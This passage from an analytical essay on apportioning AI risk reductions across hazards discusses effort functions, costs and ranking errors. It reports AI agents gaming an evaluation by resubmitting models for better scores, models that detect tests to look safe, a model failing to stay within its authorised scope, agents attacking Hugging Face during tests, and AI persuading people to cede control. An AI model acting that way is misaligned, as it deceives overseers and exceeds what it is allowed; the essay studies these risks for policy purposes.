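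It would also discourage developers from funding research on controlling AI systems. If such research reduced the immaturity rating from 10 to 5, the share for loss of control would fall from 65 to 48 per cent, so developers who funded it would face a stricter goal than those who avoided it. Ignoring severity is also a problem here, because loss of control might do more harm than most cyberattacks.

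I would be a mistake, though, simply to reverse the ratings and give the least understood hazard the smallest allowance.

Nobody could verify that goal either. Touzet and colleagues found that five other industries, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. For example, aviation has a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A regulator could likewise require particular safeguards against loss of control, whatever its estimated probability. Touzet and colleagues concede that it is hard to give firm guarantees for today's models, because developers train them on data instead of designing their internal parts.

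Ratings may also fail to distinguish between hazards. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the five most severe risks had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. An allocation based on those averages would give the five risks nearly equal shares, so it would differ little from equal apportionment.

### What a reduction costs

Cost-weighted allocation needs an effort function for each hazard. Saeri and colleagues provide part of one, because they also asked for probabilities assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks.

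| Risk | Chance of catastrophe in five years, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The survey had no question about what the efforts would cost, and different experts may have imagined different policies. Reducing competition between developers would be the best use of money if all four reductions cost the same, but the worst if it cost three times as much as each of the others.

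Prices are available for a much narrower task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, checked its scores on several safety benchmarks and tried again.

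The best methods improved all ten behaviours, and also did so on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems where human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The humans had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. This excludes the cost of the computers that train the model.

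An analyst could turn such records into an effort function for a benchmark score. In one test on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, the full set-up closed 29.4 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. If that gap is treated as the failure rate, a second step with the same percentage reduction would bring the rate down to about half its original value. Under the logarithmic effort function, both steps would take the same effort.

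It is less clear how reliably the spending produces a reduction. The winning method is the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead is luck. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a better score. They excluded those attempts, but warn that more determined cheating could manipulate the evaluation. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

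The larger difficulty is that the agents need a benchmark score to raise. A new or very rare failure has no benchmark, so no amount of spending on this method would reduce it. Even for a behaviour with a good benchmark, nobody knows how much a better score lowers the probability of a catastrophe. The experiment therefore does not show what it would cost to achieve the reductions in catastrophic risk in the survey, which gives no prices itself.

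Developers also sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. To build an effort function from such delays, one would also need to know how much risk each week of delay removes.

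The developer's costs also differ from society's. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company that slows down loses ground to its competitors, while the public gets most of the benefit. A developer minimising its own costs would therefore choose smaller reductions than a regulator that counts everyone's costs.

### When one fix worsens another hazard

The optimisation assumes that spending on one hazard leaves the others unchanged, which may not hold for AI. Chen and colleagues note that a training method that teaches a model to answer consistently can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has.

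Chen and colleagues therefore changed the procedure when an agent worked on an early version of a large commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had to address all ten behaviours together, and they rejected any method that made one of the behaviours significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it better at detecting tests. A model that detects tests could score well and still behave badly in use. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

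A measure that reduces one hazard can also affect others, which changes the cost of reducing the total rate. Suppose $100,000 of training lowers the annual rate of catastrophic misuse from 0.010 to 0.004 but raises the rate for loss of control from 0.001 to 0.003. The total rate falls by 0.004 rather than 0.006, so each unit of reduction costs 50 per cent more than it would if only misuse were counted. Engineers can still find the cheapest plan by equalising marginal costs if they count each measure's effect on every hazard. With ten hazards and one measure for each, however, they would have to estimate up to 90 side effects as well as ten direct effects.

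Some measures reduce one hazard without reducing another. Shelving a model's release prevents the public from misusing it, but does not prevent accidents while the developer uses it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

### Using rough numbers to set priorities

Defenders of quantitative models can accept most of these objections and still use the numbers. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement about the order of interventions may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. Suppose two models estimate how much annual damage three equally expensive safeguards would prevent:

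| Safeguard | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | $5 million |
| B | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| C | $5 million | $1 million |

The models differ by as much as tenfold, but A is the better first purchase under both. They would be much less useful for enforcing a limit, because a developer could pass under one model and fail under the other. Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction for models that cover only some possible attacks. Such models give a lower bound on the risk, which can help to choose between safeguards but cannot show that a system is safe.

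A ranking of hazards can also be wrong. Saeri and colleagues found that overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts named their top three concerns, but 20th by severity. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), experts ranked five scenarios in which AI persuades people to give up control. Their rankings differed because they were based on differing estimates of how effective the persuasion would be. One expert thought persuasion would raise the chance of a harmful decision by less than 5 per cent, since AI monitors would catch the problem anyway.

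If each of two estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of f, their order is certain to be right only if the larger is more than f² times the smaller. With threefold errors, the ratio must exceed 9. The first estimates in the ARINC example meet this condition, since the cyberattack rate is ten times the rate for a biological attack, which is ten times the rate for loss of control. With tenfold errors, the ratio must exceed 100, and no ratio in the example does.

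Rough models can also show which missing data would help most. Murray and colleagues publish their figures partly so that experts can find exactly where they disagree. In the ransomware model, the widest disagreement was about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage they do. Better records of these would probably narrow the estimate more than another benchmark of hacking skill would.
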